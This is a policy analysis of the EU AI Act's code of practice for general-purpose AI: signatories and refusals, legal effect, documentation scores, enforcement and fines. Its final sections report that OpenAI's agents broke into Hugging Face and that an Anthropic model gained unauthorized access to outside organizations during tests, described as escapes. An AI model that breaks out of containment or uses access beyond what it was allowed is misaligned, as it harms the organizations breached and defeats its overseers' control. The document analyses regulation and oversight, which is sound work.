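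The European Commission promises that signatories to a code will have less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means". The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This resembles comply or explain, except that the explanation goes to a regulator that can reject it.

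### What following the code proves

The Act's wording supports the view that signatories to a code do not have a presumption of conformity, although published accounts disagree. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but they give the presumption only to providers that comply with the standard. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

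| Route | What the provider has to show | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It follows the code's commitments | Recognized evidence of compliance, but no presumption |
| Harmonised standard | It meets the standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers |
| Neither | Its own methods are adequate | The Commission assesses those methods |

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes the code as a guide to demonstrating compliance but states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

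Suppose the Commission suspects that a company has protected a model poorly against theft. If the company met a harmonised security standard, the Commission would have to show that the company had still broken the law. If the company followed the code instead, the Commission could ask it to explain why those measures were enough for this model. The difference may be small in practice, since the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for doing what the Commission had called adequate.

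### Who signed and who refused

The table shows the position of the companies on the Commission's current list, plus Meta.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters (21) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
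| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta argued taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Google also worried that the code could slow AI in Europe, but signed it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

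The number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter, because that chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A small company that builds translation software can sign it without having to change anything it does.

The list has also shrunk. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a February briefing, counted 29 signatories, which matches an earlier version of the list with 28 full signatories and xAI. Since then, eight little-known signatories, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, have disappeared from the list, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission's list gives no reason for the departures. Some of the eight may never have had a general-purpose model. If so, they had no duties under Articles 53 and 55, and their signatures meant little.

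### Whether the label or the law explains the pattern

Companies had to weigh signing the code against proving compliance in some other way. Suppose a company would spend 10 to obey the Act by its own methods and another 3 to prove this to the regulator, for a total of 13. Signing raises the cost of obeying to 11, because the code requires some measures that the company thinks unnecessary, but lowers the cost of proof to 1. The total falls to 12, so the company signs. A company that strongly objects to the copyright chapter might put the cost of obeying under the code at 14. Signing would then cost it 15 in total, so it refuses.

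Without the Act, refusing to sign would carry no penalty for either company. They would sign only if the benefit to their reputation or business exceeded the cost of the code's measures. The Act's legal obligations therefore give companies a reason to sign that a voluntary code alone would not.

The non-binding label still matters because it lets companies refuse to sign. Meta's record suggests that it objects more to legal consequences than to safety promises. It signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which were not backed by law, but rejected the EU code, which a regulator would use. However, the EU code also covers copyright and is much more detailed, so Meta might have refused it even without the Act.

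Nine of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have signed the EU safety chapter. Some of the other 11 may be avoiding the chapter because it has legal consequences, as several online platforms avoided the EU's disinformation code when it gained legal force. Others may not offer a model in the EU powerful enough for the chapter to matter.

Mistral's case suggests the opposite. It promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so by June 2026. By signing the EU code, it also committed to writing a framework for any model with systemic risk and giving it to the AI Office. The public can't check whether Mistral has filed one, but if it has, the code has achieved something that the Seoul promise did not.

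### A second code with many more signatories

The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. A code of practice on these duties, finished in 2026, reportedly has more than 180 signatories, over eight times as many as the general-purpose code has.

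Many more organizations have a reason to sign the marking code than the general-purpose code. The advertising group Dentsu, which is not known for developing AI models, signed the marking code in August 2026. If 2,000 organizations had a reason to sign the marking code and 40 had a reason to sign the general-purpose code, 180 signatures would be a 9 percent adoption rate for the first and 21 would be 53 percent for the second. Nobody has published how many organizations actually have a reason to sign each code, so the totals can't show which one companies find more attractive. Marking content is also a narrower commitment than managing every systemic risk from a frontier model.

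The marking code does provide a clear example of changed conduct. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced that future Claude models would produce watermarked text. The watermark slightly influences the model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect but readers can't. Anthropic said that it and several other major providers were making this change to comply with the Act. Some critics claimed that watermarks would make the writing worse, so the decision at least slightly harmed Anthropic's reputation.

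The law seems to be the main reason for the timing, because the duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and companies' earlier efforts to mark content had been largely voluntary. The code probably influenced the method. Its drafters discussed with major providers how short a text could be before a watermark would harm its quality, and settled on 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The code may also have helped developers coordinate, since a developer worried about losing customers over watermarks could expect other signatories to use them too.

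### Documentation scores for signatories and others

Evidence on whether signatories of the general-purpose code behave differently is much thinner. The main public comparison comes from *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Germany's federal printing company built to help public bodies choose AI models. *MÖVE* scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions based on the Act's requirements, with a maximum score of 42.

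The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6, and the other 21 averaged 26.3. Dalerci and colleagues call the difference marginal, and it comes almost entirely from one area.

| Area of documentation | Signatories' models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
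| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The researchers think business models explain these results. The signatories in the sample are Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which sell access to models and need to tell customers what uses they permit. More of the other models have open weights, and publishing weights usually involves explaining how the model is built and how to get it. This selection effect could produce the whole pattern in the table even if the code had no effect.

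A single model can also noticeably change the averages. The lowest score, 18, went to another group's modified version of a Mistral model. Excluding it raises the non-signatories' average to about 26.7 and removes nearly a third of the gap. The highest score, 38, went to a model from Swiss AI, which had not signed the code but designed the model with the Act in mind.

Many of the models are also too old for a good test. GPT-4o and Gemma 2, for example, came out in 2024, a year before the code. Providers can update old documentation, but for models already on the market in August 2025, the Commission can't enforce the Act's rules until August 2027.

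The comparison offers almost no evidence about the safety chapter. It scores documentation, but the safety chapter is about how companies evaluate and control dangerous capabilities. More than half of the models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models that chapter was written for. Even for the transparency chapter, outsiders can score only what a company publishes. The chapter's documentation form is mainly for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, so a signatory could complete the whole form and still score badly.

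Audits of the safety frameworks themselves would be more useful, but there appears to be no public assessment of those filed under the code. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator therefore gets better information than under earlier voluntary schemes, but outside researchers still depend on what companies choose to release.

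### The year without fines

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It also promised that during that year the AI Office would assume signatories were acting in good faith, even if they had not implemented every commitment immediately after signing.

This period is a useful test because the duties were already legally binding but the regulator could not yet impose fines. One duty was to publish a summary of training data, but many companies had provided little information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026). Making the duty legally binding was evidently not enough to make them comply. Some of the missing summaries may have been for older models, whose providers have until August 2027, so the rate of breach is uncertain.

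On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Refusing to provide information can by itself lead to a fine.

These penalties are large enough to change a decision that California's would not. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If complying meant delaying a model, costing the company €50 million, it would have a financial reason to comply if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above about 8 percent. The real threshold is probably higher, because the Commission must set fines in proportion to the breach and may never impose the maximum.

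The Commission's capacity to find breaches also matters. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### The first requests for information

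The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. The Commission asked how they kept people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Some providers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

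The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Even the longer version of the signatory list had only 28 companies that accepted the copyright chapter, so at least a few of the companies questioned had not signed it, and this did not exempt them from the AI Office's scrutiny.

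The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer one, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply. Before August, companies could decline to share information without risking a fine.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. According to Mätzler, the new requests showed that the AI Office expected companies to have prepared their documentation and either signed the code or complied "with its three chapters another way". If this account is accurate, the AI Office is using the code as a benchmark for all companies, including those that rejected it.

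It is harder to tell what companies changed because of the August deadline. In May, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices matched the EU code, and Anthropic announced its watermark in August. Security changes are more difficult to attribute to the deadline because, at about the time the Commission gained its powers, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies would have had strong reasons to improve their security even without an EU AI law.

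### How firmly the code binds signatories

The code seems more binding in practice than its label implies. Signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which uses the meetings to explain how it interprets the text. In July 2026 the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. Uuk reports that the AI Office said companies could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures.

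Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the company itself decides when competitors' conduct frees it from following its industry-wide recommendations. The EU code is also officially voluntary, but a signatory that cited a rival's bad behavior as a justification would have to defend that argument to a regulator that had already said it would rarely accept it.

The Commission has also published a legal analysis that treats the code much like a statute. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each term, then applies general principles of EU law. It includes a detailed checklist of what companies should do. Staff who receive such a checklist may well treat it as compulsory, as many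 drug company employees treat FDA guidance.

Critics have reason to worry about the code's voluntary status, though. It allowed Meta to avoid the specific commitments altogether and xAI to accept only one of the three chapters. Both companies must still obey the Act, but it is far less precise. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. A company that rejects the code can therefore dispute whether the law requires those measures at all.

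Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's reliance on codes and standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, because it gives companies wide discretion and a role in writing the rules. This problem affects signatories too, since a company that writes its own framework under the code can choose some of the thresholds by which the AI Office will judge it.

How much Meta gained by refusing to sign depends on what the Commission accepts as "adequate means". If the Commission demands the equivalent of every measure in the code, Meta has kept little freedom and taken on extra paperwork. If it accepts much less, signatories have taken on burdens that a competitor avoided, and some may want to leave. The Commission has not yet published a decision that shows which of these is closer to its approach.

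The word "voluntary" seems to have affected who signed the code more than how signatories behave. Once a company has signed, its incentives come mainly from the Act and the AI Office, and those incentives would be the same if the code's first page left the word out. This is an inference from how the system works, since no companies signed an identical code with a different label.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

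The first serious test of these rules concerns two companies that signed the whole code. It follows the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Voluntary disclosure did not satisfy the regulator, even though both companies had a reason to appear cooperative.

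On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the Act.

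The inquiries show that signing does not protect a company from scrutiny. But they are not evidence that signatories are less safe than other developers, because the Commission is responding to incidents that the two companies disclosed themselves. A developer that kept quiet about a similar escape, or never noticed it, would have attracted less attention.

The companies may also have a legal defense. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing if the model unexpectedly gets out.

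The code's safety chapter covers risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exemption applies to these incidents, signatories would have no binding duty behind their promises about containing models during internal tests, and a company could break them without risking a fine under the Act.
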